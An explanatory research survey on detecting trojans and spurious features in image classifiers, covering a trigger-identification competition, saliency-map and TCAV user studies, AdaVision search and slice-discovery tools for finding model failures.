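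This works because a trojan can also affect how the network classifies ordinary images. If a spoon is the trigger for "lawn mower", the trojaned network may give that label to some pictures from ImageNet's "wooden spoon" class, which a clean network almost never does. "Wooden spoon" then joins the list of classes that the trojaned network confuses with "lawn mower". When the UNIST team had several candidate patches, one that the network classified as a wooden spoon was therefore more likely to show the trigger than one that it classified as a tractor.

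TextCAVs, which tests a classifier's sensitivity to typed phrases, also used a clean network in the competition. A language model listed words related to each ImageNet class, and the tool ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each word than an ordinary ImageNet network was. This difference is small for words such as "insect", to which both networks should be sensitive. For this entry, crowd workers saw the top five words instead of pictures.

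### What did crowd workers recognise?

RFLA-Gen2 came first and set a new record. FEUD was second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. Reese and colleagues report scores for FEUD that average 45%, so RFLA-Gen2 must have been the only entry to beat 49%.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from comparing the two networks. UNIST (2024) credited both the team's idea for better pictures and its careful adjustment of settings. The team knew the twelve triggers, so the record may be partly due to tuning the method to them.

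FEUD's results are more informative because its captions often show where it went wrong.

| Trigger | Wrong label | What FEUD's caption described | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | A yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | Albatross | A clownfish in water | 92% |
| Green star | Orangutan | A green star | 45% |
| Strawberry | Goose | A bitten piece of fruit | 17% |
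| Jaguar | Vizsla (a dog) | A dog in grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Ice cream | A plate of food with bananas | 5% |
| Jellybeans | Ruler | A dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood grain | Capuchin (a monkey) | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork | Cicada | A fork on a plate | 85% |
| Apple | Bucket | A blue and green object in someone's hands | 3% |
| Sandwich | Cellphone | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
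| Donut | Spoonbill | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |

FEUD averaged 59% for patches, 12.5% for styles and 63% for objects. The closest older tool, the adversarial patch made directly from pixels, scored 30% overall. FEUD's first stage is similar, and most of its advantage came from objects, on which the older tool scored 25%. The last two stages may explain this, because a diffusion model can turn a vague sandwich into a recognizable one. But FEUD's first stage also differs from the older tool, and the survey did not test the rough patches it produces separately.

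FEUD did much worse than the older tools on the apple. Only 3% of people recognised it from FEUD's pictures, compared with 94% of those who saw the output of all nine older tools. Since 3% is far below the chance rate, FEUD's pictures must have looked clearly like something else. One of the wrong options was a bottle, and a blue and green object in someone's hands could easily look like one. FEUD did better on the donut, which 76% recognised, compared with 45% for the nine tools together.

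A correct caption didn't always lead participants to the right answer either. FEUD's caption identified the green star exactly, but fewer than half of the participants chose it, perhaps because the wrong options for that question were similar-looking pictures.

In any pair of entries, each did better than the other on at least one trojan. Casper and colleagues take this as support for using a varied set of tools. They also conclude that people can discover patch and object trojans, because at least one method from the benchmark or the competition worked for each such trojan. An investigator would still have to work out which method to believe. For example, FEUD's picture of the apple trojan is as realistic as the picture of the sandwich, so the investigator would have no reason to distrust it.

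### Naming the secret triggers

Five entrants tried the secret challenge. Four used the new tools, and the fifth, Nguyen, used SNAFUE, which looks for natural photographs that resemble synthetic patches. A tick in the table marks a correct guess.

| | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrong label* | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag | |
| *Success rate of the trojan* | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% | |
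| RFLA-Gen2 | ✓ (wooden spoon) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ (flowerpot) | 4 |
| TextCAVs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | ✓ | Basket | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| SNAFUE | ✓ | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Fifteen correct guesses out of 20 is a strong result, because somebody guessing without a list would almost never connect a lawn mower with a spoon. Four of the five entrants also named the chair, although that trojan worked on fewer than one picture in five, which is further evidence that a trojan doesn't have to work often to be discoverable.

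The order of the entries changed, too. Prototype Generation came last in the survey but identified as many secret triggers as FEUD, and TextCAVs rose from third place to a tie for first. This may be because their output suits experts better than crowd workers. A developer of Prototype Generation knows which shapes the method usually produces and can ignore them, and a developer of TextCAVs can keep trying new phrases. The change may also reflect the types of trigger, since the survey included patches and styles but every secret trigger was an object. With only four secret triggers, one more correct guess would have changed the ranking.

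The 75% figure covers only people who submitted guesses, and those who found nothing may not have submitted any. It also reflects any other methods the entrants used to find the answers. They could have found object triggers without synthetic images. The fork trojan involved about one in every 1,500 training pictures. If spoons are equally common, about 33 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures contain one, and the spoon trojan would make the network label about eight of those as lawn mowers. Someone with a clean network could compare its labels with the trojaned network's, pick out the pictures whose label had changed to "lawn mower", and look for what they had in common. RFLA-Gen2's list of confused classes comes close to this. This method would not reveal a smiley sticker, because ordinary photographs don't include it.

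The wrong guesses were all different. Taking the most common answer for each trojan, counting "flowerpot" as a potted plant, would have identified all four triggers. Five guesses from five methods are a small sample, but the result is encouraging for anyone who runs several tools and looks for recurring features.

### How much does a clean model help?

Both entries that named all four triggers compared the suspect network with a clean one, and the other three methods did not. By itself, this is weak evidence that the comparison helped. If it made no difference, the two entries that used it would still be the top two of five one time in ten. The teams also differed in skill, effort and method.

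The other entrants' mistakes make the explanation more convincing. A basket and a barrel look something like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag. A clean network would probably associate these things with the same labels, so comparing against one would have ruled them out. The white dog and the Christmas tree are harder to explain this way.

The competition was close to ideal for such a comparison. Casper and colleagues had made the trojaned network by training a standard ImageNet network for two more passes, and similar networks are free to download. Two networks with such a recent common origin probably still use their activations in much the same way, so it makes sense to subtract one sensitivity from the other. Doing so with separately trained networks would be riskier.

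Whether an investigator has a clean model for comparison depends on where the suspect model came from. If a company trains a public network further on its own pictures, the investigator can compare the result with the original. But if an attacker planted the trojan in the public network, both models have it and the comparison won't reveal it. The further training can also teach the model legitimate new skills, which will appear among the differences.

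Often no suitable reference model is available. A hospital that buys a fracture detector from a vendor can't download a version without the fault, and if it had enough labelled X-rays to train its own model, it might not need the vendor's. A model for a similar task may still serve as a rough reference, but the comparison will turn up more irrelevant differences.

Comparing a suspect model with a reference model reveals only what the suspect model learned and the reference did not, so it can miss spurious features that both rely on. The 89 ImageNet models in *Spuriosity Rankings* tended to have trouble with the same classes when spurious features were absent. If two models both rely on water to recognise otters, subtracting one from the other removes "water" from the results. The reference model therefore has to be trained on data without the accidental link.

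A person's knowledge can sometimes replace the clean network. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that an expert could set aside the ranked phrases that belong with the class and type in new ones to investigate anything odd. Anyone can see that a spoon doesn't belong on the list for "lawn mower", but boxing gloves on the list for "punching bag" are harder to judge because they look normal whether or not somebody planted them.

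### Why did styles remain so hard?

The competition made little progress on style triggers. Casper and colleagues say the problem may lie with the tools, the crowd workers or both.

FEUD's captions suggest that the tool itself was at fault. Nobody could be expected to identify jaguar fur from a description of a dog on a lawn, or elephant skin from a description of a plate of bananas. In three of the four cases, the caption seems to describe the target class or something close to it: a dog for "vizsla", food for "ice cream", and a tree branch for "capuchin". The penalty on resemblance to the target evidently didn't keep these features out. Reese and colleagues explain that the team developed FEUD mainly for patch triggers, and a small square pasted into a picture is a poor way to represent a texture that covers the whole scene.

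Researchers could separate the two explanations with a simple control, showing crowd workers ordinary pictures repainted in the jaguar style and asking them the same eight-option question. If most people chose the jaguar, the tools would be the problem. If they still chose at random, even a perfect reconstruction would not help them. The secret challenge provides no evidence for either explanation because it included no style trojans.

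### What became of the entries?

Nicolson and colleagues then tested TextCAVs on the biased chest X-ray network. They had planted that bias themselves, so the secret triggers are the better test of whether the tool can reveal something its user doesn't know.

Reese and colleagues included FEUD in the final report of the TrojAI programme as a way to make reconstructed triggers easier to interpret. They argue that a reconstructed trigger is useful evidence of a trojan, but that people often can't tell what it shows, which makes the fault harder to repair. The results they report for FEUD come from the competition, so they don't establish how well it works on other networks. Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision* describes FEUD as a method that detects trojans. This overstates what FEUD does, because the user has to supply the target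 class and none of the three stages determines whether that class has a trojan.

Other researchers have since made more use of diffusion models in the search for triggers. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) uses one to reconstruct the trigger itself, whereas FEUD uses one only after it has made a patch. DISTIL also does not need the clean training data that earlier reconstruction methods required, which would suit an investigator who has only the finished model.

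## Can people notice a spurious feature they were not told about?

People can notice a spurious feature they were not told about when it fills much of the picture, but there is much weaker evidence that they notice small or subtle ones. In the main experiment on this question, explanations made people who had not been told about the feature somewhat warier of a faulty model, but not wary enough to reject the model.

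Unlike the competition entrants, someone checking an ordinary model doesn't know which label to investigate, or even whether the model has a serious fault. In their 2022 study of planted spurious features, Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a knee arthritis detector that relies on a hospital tag. If she already suspects the tag, she can use a tool to check whether the model relies on it, but otherwise something has to draw her attention to tags first.

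### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The researchers used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty group.

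A network trained on such pictures doesn't necessarily use the signal, so the researchers measured whether it did. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the linked class c. They then added the signal and counted how often the label changed to c:

spurious score = P(label of x with the signal = c, given that the label of x without it ≠ c).

If adding the tag to 200 such X-rays makes the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

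These thresholds exclude networks that fall between spurious and normal. The fork trojan, which worked less than a third of the time, would probably have produced such a network. The study therefore covers only strong dependence, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

### Why do saliency maps raise false alarms?

Because the researchers knew where each signal was, they could draw the ideal saliency map for a spurious model, which marks only the signal. They compared real maps with it using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high.

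They tested four gradient-based methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Method | Spurious model's map and the ideal map | Normal model's map and the ideal map | The two models' maps, no tag in the picture |
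|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column of scores shows how well each method reveals a known signal, and all four did reasonably well. The second column measures false alarms. Adding the tag rarely changes a normal model's label, yet the maps for that model still matched the tag with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a map would have little reason to conclude that the model depended on it.

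All four methods rely on the gradient, which measures sensitivity to small changes, not whether the tag decides the label. A tag has sharp, bright edges, and the early layers of a network respond to edges in any picture. The gradient can therefore be noticeable around the letters even if the later layers weight them too little to affect the label.

Rescaling can make a faint response look strong. Suppose the largest gradient in a picture falls on the tag in both models, but is 0.1 in the spurious model and 0.001 in the normal one. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 makes the tag appear equally bright in both. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, rescaled their maps this way before comparing them.

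Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, produced a similar effect in a simple shape-classification task. They added a bright pixel to the top left corner of some test pictures. The network had never seen this pixel in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it, but several of the four explanation methods tested marked it as important. Some of these marks may be accurate in a narrow sense, since an unfamiliar bright pixel can slightly shift the network's score without changing its predicted label.

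The similarity index may also inflate the scores. The ideal map for a tag is blank apart from one small patch, so any mostly blank map will resemble it somewhat, even if it misses the tag. The gap between the spurious and normal models is therefore more informative than either score alone, and for the tag on hand X-rays it was only 0.09 to 0.21.

Guided backpropagation had the highest score in every column, which is suspicious. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, starting from the last layer, and this method's maps hardly changed when they randomized the later layers. The maps therefore reveal little about how those layers affect the network's decision.

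TCAV, which measures a class's sensitivity to a concept defined by example pictures, was less prone to false alarms. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and found none in normal models.

### When the signal is missing from the evidence

The last column of the table is meant to represent the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without it. If the spurious model's maps look the same as a normal model's, nothing will alert her to the problem. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag.

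That conclusion is plausible, but the scores aren't enough to establish it. Three of the four are between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the researchers' rule, so the maps did differ. The tag may not have caused the difference, because the maps of two normal models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much. Comparing pairs of normal models would settle this. In any case, the engineer usually has no normal model to compare with, and she couldn't tell from a difference between two maps that she should look for a tag.

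Showing people only images without the signal is also a harsh test of whether they can notice an ordinary spurious feature. If a user's test X-rays come from the same hospital as the training data, many will contain the tag the classifier relies on. She may see the tag but fail to recognise it as evidence of a problem, or dismiss it because saliency maps often highlight lettering.

The other methods also depended on somebody choosing the right input:

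- **TCAV** can test only the concepts that somebody supplies. A radiologist marked pictures of the wrist and other bones and joints that doctors use to judge age. The scores for these medical concepts did not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. This makes sense, because a model can respond to wrists in the usual way and also respond to a tag.
- **Influence functions** estimate which training pictures most affect the model's error on a given picture. When the researchers started from a picture with a known signal, more of the top-ranked training pictures from a spurious model contained that signal. But someone first has to choose such a picture and then notice what the results have in common.

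A common measure of influence functions can even make a faulty model look sound. It counts how many of the top-ranked training pictures belong to the same class as the test picture, on the assumption that a good model should rank pictures of the same class as most relevant. The planted signal appeared in only one class, so a model that relied on it also tended to rank pictures from that class highly, which improved its score.

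ACE is meant to discover concepts automatically, without a person having to guess them first. It cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. When the researchers tested the segmentation step on the planted signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures they tried, and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Nearly every method had trouble with blur. On the hand X-rays, saliency maps from spurious models had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 to the ideal map for blur. The measure may explain part of this drop, since the ideal map for a blurred background is bright over a large area and a mostly dark map no longer resembles it. TCAV also had trouble detecting reliance on blur, even though the researchers tested for it directly.

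### What did 200 people recommend?

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge a dog-breed classifier. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training pictures, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

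| What people saw | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: spurious model | Informed: normal model | Informed: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed people who used TCAV rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2. Uninformed people gave it a median of 3 with any of the three explanations and 4 without one. The researchers found that the difference between each explanation group and the control group was statistically significant.

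A drop in rating from 4 to 3 could mean that the explanations helped people notice something wrong, or that explanations make people more cautious. Uninformed people with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model 4, so they did not mark every model down, and their tools may have given them some real information about the fault. The influential training pictures seem more likely to have made people cautious in general, since people who saw them gave both models 3.

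Being informed seems to have helped TCAV users less than the rejection suggests. Informed TCAV users rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, the same gap as among uninformed TCAV users. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which moved the spurious model from neutral to negative. That matters for a decision about deployment, but it doesn't show that informed users were better at telling the models apart.

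Gaps of one point are weak evidence, though. Informed people who saw only predictions rated the spurious model one point higher than the normal one, so a gap of this size can appear in the wrong direction even when people see no explanations. Medians can also exaggerate small changes. If 13 of 25 people rate a model 4 and the other 12 rate it 3, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if one person switches from 4 to 3. The results are consistent with modest help from SmoothGrad and TCAV, but they do not establish it.

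It also matters who prepares the evidence. If TCAV scores that include one for "tag" help an engineer notice that a classifier relies on tags, she noticed it partly because a colleague had already thought of tags.

### Why did people do better with planted backgrounds?

The 2020 study gave more encouraging results. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most of them with experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The researchers had trained one model on pictures in which each of ten dog breeds had its own planted background, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas. Participants saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and used the same five-point scale.

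With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the spurious one. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models, and the average was higher for the spurious model (3.05) than for the normal one (2.81). For each kind of map, most people said the spurious model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some still recommended the model.

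The signal was much easier to see than a tag. It filled the background of every training picture, and the pictures that people judged contained it too. A map that marks the canyon instead of the beagle is more obviously wrong than one that marks a small tag as well as the dog. The pictures may have looked suspicious even without the maps, since the researchers had pasted cut-out dogs in front of sand dunes and waterfalls. The study did not report ratings from people who saw only the predictions, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

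The same people relied little on the maps when the predictions were wrong. They firmly rejected a model trained on random labels and one whose last layer the researchers had scrambled, mainly because the models misidentified the dogs' breeds. A model that relies on a spurious feature doesn't give this clue, because its labels are usually right as long as the feature is present.

### Learning to predict the wolf classifier

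*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a bias-detection experiment that returned to the wolves and huskies. The researchers asked people to predict a biased classifier's answers rather than say whether they trusted it, reasoning that someone who understands the classifier's rule should be able to apply it to new pictures. Fel's doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), also describes the experiment.

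Each of 242 people completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new pictures. While studying, one group saw no explanations, and others saw maps from one of six saliency methods. Nobody saw maps during the test, so the maps could not give away the answers. The classifier got half of the pictures wrong, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help.

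By the third round, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly. People who had seen Grad-CAM maps, which show roughly which regions activate a late layer in favour of the class, predicted 84.1%. Colin and colleagues also divided accuracy with explanations by accuracy without them, combining the three rounds. This ratio was 1.34 for Grad-CAM, 1.22 for occlusion and 1.20 for SmoothGrad, and all three methods were significantly better than no explanation.

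The original wolf study had no such comparison group. Colin and colleagues also gave one group maps that highlighted visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group did slightly worse than people with no maps (a ratio of 0.95), so Grad-CAM's benefit did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

Nobody told the participants about the snow, but the experiment made it fairly easy to discover. The background was large and visible, and the classifier got half of the pictures wrong, for example by calling a husky on snow a wolf. Such mistakes would be rare in a normal test set with the same link between snow and wolves. The task also did not require participants to judge whether relying on snow was a fault, so someone could predict the classifier perfectly and still think snow was a sensible clue.

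These conditions probably explain most of the difference from the 2022 study. SmoothGrad helped here but did not lead people in the 2022 study to reject the spurious dog classifier, so the choice of saliency method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2022 study did not include Grad-CAM, the most successful method here.

The benefit disappeared on the harder task of predicting whether a standard ImageNet network would label an animal a kit fox or a red fox, where none of the six methods helped people. Colin and colleagues suggest that saliency maps show which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features of those parts matter. For example, a map can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether their shape, size or colour matters. They found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

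Blur has the same problem, because even a perfect map of the blur model would only highlight the background. A person would probably suspect something in the background, such as grass or furniture, and could test many backgrounds before thinking of sharpness.

### What have newer studies added?

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the prediction task with 465 people and concept-based explanations, including those from their own tool, *VisionLogic*. The tool adds late-layer features in order of contribution until they reproduce the network's prediction. It then looks for the part of the image each feature depends on by blurring regions until the feature switches off. For wolves and huskies, concepts from ACE were barely better than no explanation (a ratio of 1.01). People using VisionLogic did significantly better than those using ACE or CRAFT, another tool that extracts concepts automatically.

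This supports the idea that people benefit from evidence about what a network responds to, as well as where. However, VisionLogic would probably not connect the feature that detects the planted blur to the background. Its test replaces a region with a blurred version, and blurring an already blurred background changes very little, so the feature would stay on.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studied models that make predictions through a set of concepts a person can inspect. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked which concepts they considered spurious. The tool showed them the candidate concepts, so they only had to recognise a spurious one, which is easier than thinking of one. Six sessions are too few to estimate how often people in general would succeed.

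### Do thousands of phrases remove the need to guess?

The main reply to the 2022 study is that an engineer doesn't have to think of the right concept if a tool can easily test thousands. TextCAVs, which scores typed phrases, supports this. On Nicolson and colleagues' biased chest X-ray network, sentences about support devices dominated the top of its ranking, although nobody had singled out devices when choosing the sentences. A reader who hadn't been told about the bias would probably have noticed the pattern.

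The list still has to contain a suitable phrase. Radiologists write about patients and their devices, so they have little reason to mention three letters in the corner of an image. A better list would add general phrases about lettering, borders and image quality, which could be prepared once and reused for every model.

People would also have to judge which results matter. Even for the network without the planted bias, about a quarter of the top sentences mentioned devices. Someone with only that network would have to decide whether this was suspicious, much as someone with a single saliency map has to decide whether a highlighted tag matters. Testing more phrases makes this harder, because more harmless phrases will score highly by chance.

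*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) reduces the dependence on a prepared list. Its method finds the parts of recordings that explain a sound classifier's decisions, has several models caption them, and uses a language model to pick out recurring concepts for a person to check. A similar method could work for pictures. Nobody would then need to prepare a phrase for the tag, but the tag would have to appear in the pictures, and the captions would have to mention it.

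Blur is harder for all these tools. A user can type "blurred background" only after thinking of it, and a captioning model is more likely to describe the dog. CLIP must also represent blur separately from the things that usually accompany it in photographs, such as portraits and close-ups. Even then, TextCAVs has to translate the phrase into the classifier's activations. TCAV could not reliably detect the blur even from example pictures, which contain more information about it than a phrase does, so TextCAVs probably would not do much better.

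The spurious score suggests a simpler test that needs no explanation of the model. An engineer who suspects a tag can paste it onto pictures and count how many labels change. She could also run a standard set of edits that blur the background, add lettering or stripes, or alter the brightness, whether or not she suspects any of them. If the set included close copies of the three planted signals, it should expose all three, because each spurious model changed its label on more than 85% of the pictures that received its signal. The test would miss anything she could not easily add to a picture, such as subtle differences between two X-ray scanners.

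## Does steering the search help people find failures?

A fixed set of edits can expose only the features that somebody thought to include. Users can instead search real photographs and let each mistake guide the next search. In the main study of this approach, people found nearly twice as many failures as with an ordinary phrase search. There is much less evidence that it helps them find trojans.

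### How AdaVision uses a mistake

AdaVision uses CLIP to search five billion photographs. One loop finds failures that match a phrase, and another suggests new phrases.

Suppose a user searches for "banana", marks photographs without a banana as off-topic, and marks some of the classifier's labels on the others as right or wrong. For the next round, the tool randomly picks up to three of the on-topic photographs, favoring failures. It weights each photograph by 1 − ys, where s is the classifier's confidence and y is 1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a photograph with a wrong label has a weight of 1.9 and one with a right label has a weight of 0.1, so the tool is 19 times as likely to pick the failure.

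The tool averages the embeddings of the chosen photographs, then picks a random point on the arc between this average and the embedding of the phrase. Photographs near the middle of the arc should still show bananas but also resemble the failures. If the failures were bananas on kitchen countertops, the next round would contain more countertops. After every round, the tool retrains two small classifiers that put likely failures at the top of the results and likely off-topic pictures at the bottom.

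Thinking of phrases is harder than marking photographs, so the other loop uses GPT-3, an early large language model, to suggest them. The tool prompts GPT-3 for ideas such as unusual varieties of banana, or conditions that would make a banana hard to see. It then combines the answers with phrases that have already produced many failures, and prompts GPT-3 for more. The user decides which suggestions to try, and so can skip poor ones.

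Gao and colleagues tested the blended queries separately on 12 broad phrases, labelling the first 100 photographs retrieved by the blended queries and the first 100 retrieved by the phrase alone. The blended queries found more failures, and their advantage began once they had a few failures to work from.

### Forty people and three strong models

The user study had 40 participants who had taken a graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen tested an ImageNet classifier on bananas or brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles or stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on scenes in kitchens or elementary schools.

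Each user did two rounds of 15 or 20 minutes, in random order and with a different category each time. One round used AdaVision, and the other used the same interface without suggested phrases, blended queries or automatic sorting. Once a user had found ten failures for a phrase (eight for the object detector), the phrase counted as a bug and the user had to move on. This rule kept users from reaching a high total by collecting near-identical failures.

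| | AdaVision | Same interface, not adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| People who found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| People who found two or more | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

The effect sizes for the number of failures found were moderate to large, at 0.59 for classification, 0.88 for object detection and 0.97 for captioning. Each is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of people's gains.

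The number of distinct bugs is better evidence than the number of failures, because blended queries are designed to retrieve more of the same failure. The difference between 12 people and one is unlikely to be due to luck. The comparison round removed all three adaptive features at once, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The separate test on 12 phrases suggests that the blended queries helped, and 24 of the 34 people who used the suggested phrases called them useful.

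Some of the bugs involved spurious features, such as the classifier linking countertops to "microwave" and witch hats to "cauldron". It also often labelled lemons beside tea "consomme". Other bugs came from difficult pictures, such as stop signs partly covered by snow. AdaVision looks for groups of failures whatever their cause, so the user still has to find out whether the countertop or something else in those kitchens is responsible.

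### Letting software group the mistakes

In another approach, called slice discovery, software groups a model's mistakes and people then work out what each group has in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested two such tools, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*

DOMINO embeds each test picture with CLIP, then fits a mixture model to the embeddings and the pictures' true and predicted labels. The model treats the pictures as points from several overlapping clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each. Because the model uses the labels, two similar photographs of skis can fall in different clouds if the network recognised the skis in only one of them. DOMINO returns the clouds in which the predictions differ most from the true labels.

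PlaneSpot replaces the CLIP embedding with activations from the last hidden layer of the network being tested, and adds the network's confidence. It ranks slices by error rate multiplied by number of errors, which favours faults that affect many pictures. A slice of 30 pictures with 15 errors scores 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, while a slice of five pictures with five errors scores 1 × 5 = 5.

Neither tool needs anyone to guess in advance where the model might fail. But a slice is only a set of images, and somebody has to describe it before they can address the fault.

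### How often did people describe a slice correctly?

Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and studied five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They made 20 slices with each tool and 20 more by picking the network's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at 20 pictures and described a group on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

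This produced 180 hypotheses. To check them, the researchers used CLIP to find pictures that fitted each description, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the network's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They found at least 15 pictures, the minimum required, for 136 hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

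| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |

Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant. People who looked through random, unsorted errors named a real weakness 35% of the time, so PlaneSpot's 49% is weak evidence that its grouping helped.

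Three people saw each slice. For the slices from DOMINO and PlaneSpot, their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of slices and all different for 30%. A team that asks one person to interpret a slice may therefore get an answer that a colleague would not have given. Several descriptions of one slice could still be useful if somebody tests them all.

### Why can a clear pattern be wrong?

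Johnson and colleagues found that how many of a slice's pictures matched the description did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about slices from the two tools.

Suppose, for example, that a test set has 200 pictures of giraffes standing with zebras, and the network misses the giraffe in 40 of them. Its accuracy on these pictures is 80%, close to its 83% accuracy on giraffes in general. A tool that looks for errors could still fill a slice with 20 of the 40 misses. Everyone who sees the slice will notice the zebras, and the description "giraffes with zebras" will fit every picture, but the slice leaves out the 160 pictures in which the network found the giraffe.

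*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that groups right and wrong predictions together. It subtracts the average embedding of a class from the embedding of each picture in the class, leaving a remainder that reflects the surroundings more than the object. If the average giraffe is at (4, 1) and one giraffe picture is at (4, 3), the remainder is (0, 2). The method clusters these remainders and has a multimodal model describe each cluster. Since a cluster can contain both successes and failures, its accuracy gives some indication of how well the classifier does in that kind of setting. The description may still be wrong, or may name something the pictures share that has no effect on the label.

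### Checking a hypothesis on fresh pictures

A hypothesis needs to be tested on pictures that played no part in suggesting it. AdaVision uses blended queries to find pictures that resemble earlier failures, so the share of failures a user sees during a session will usually be higher than the true rate for the phrase. To measure the failure rates of phrases that users had found, Gao and colleagues searched again with each phrase alone, took the first 50 photographs that matched it, and left out any that users had already seen.

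A high failure rate on a few pictures can be due to chance. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of ordinary banana pictures wrong, and a user finds three failures among ten new pictures of bananas on countertops. Even if countertops make no difference, three or more failures would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Somebody who tests 14 features that have no effect this way should expect about one false alarm. With 15 failures among 50 pictures, the failure rate is the same, but the probability of getting at least that many by chance is below one in 10,000.

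The search method can also distort the test, because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views of an object highest. Johnson and colleagues' network recognised broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli pictures. If the network were 60% accurate on pictures that fit someone's hypothesis, the hypothesis would count as correct because accuracy fell 28 points from the 88%, even though it was no lower than the 58% for all broccoli pictures.

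Johnson and colleagues used the CLIP sample for comparison because they reasoned that the pictures for each hypothesis shared its bias. When they compared those pictures with the whole class instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, although DOMINO still did best. They also drew the pictures from the test set that had supplied the slices, so a picture that suggested a hypothesis could later count as evidence for it. The percentages are therefore less reliable than the ranking of the tools.

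Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing users pictures that contradict their hypothesis. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023) had built something similar into *VLSlice*, a tool for finding biases in CLIP. A user might enter "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". The tool ranks a set of pictures by how well they match each phrase, then subtracts each picture's percentile for the first phrase from its percentile for the second. A picture at the 40th percentile for "person" and the 90th for "CEO" scores 0.5.

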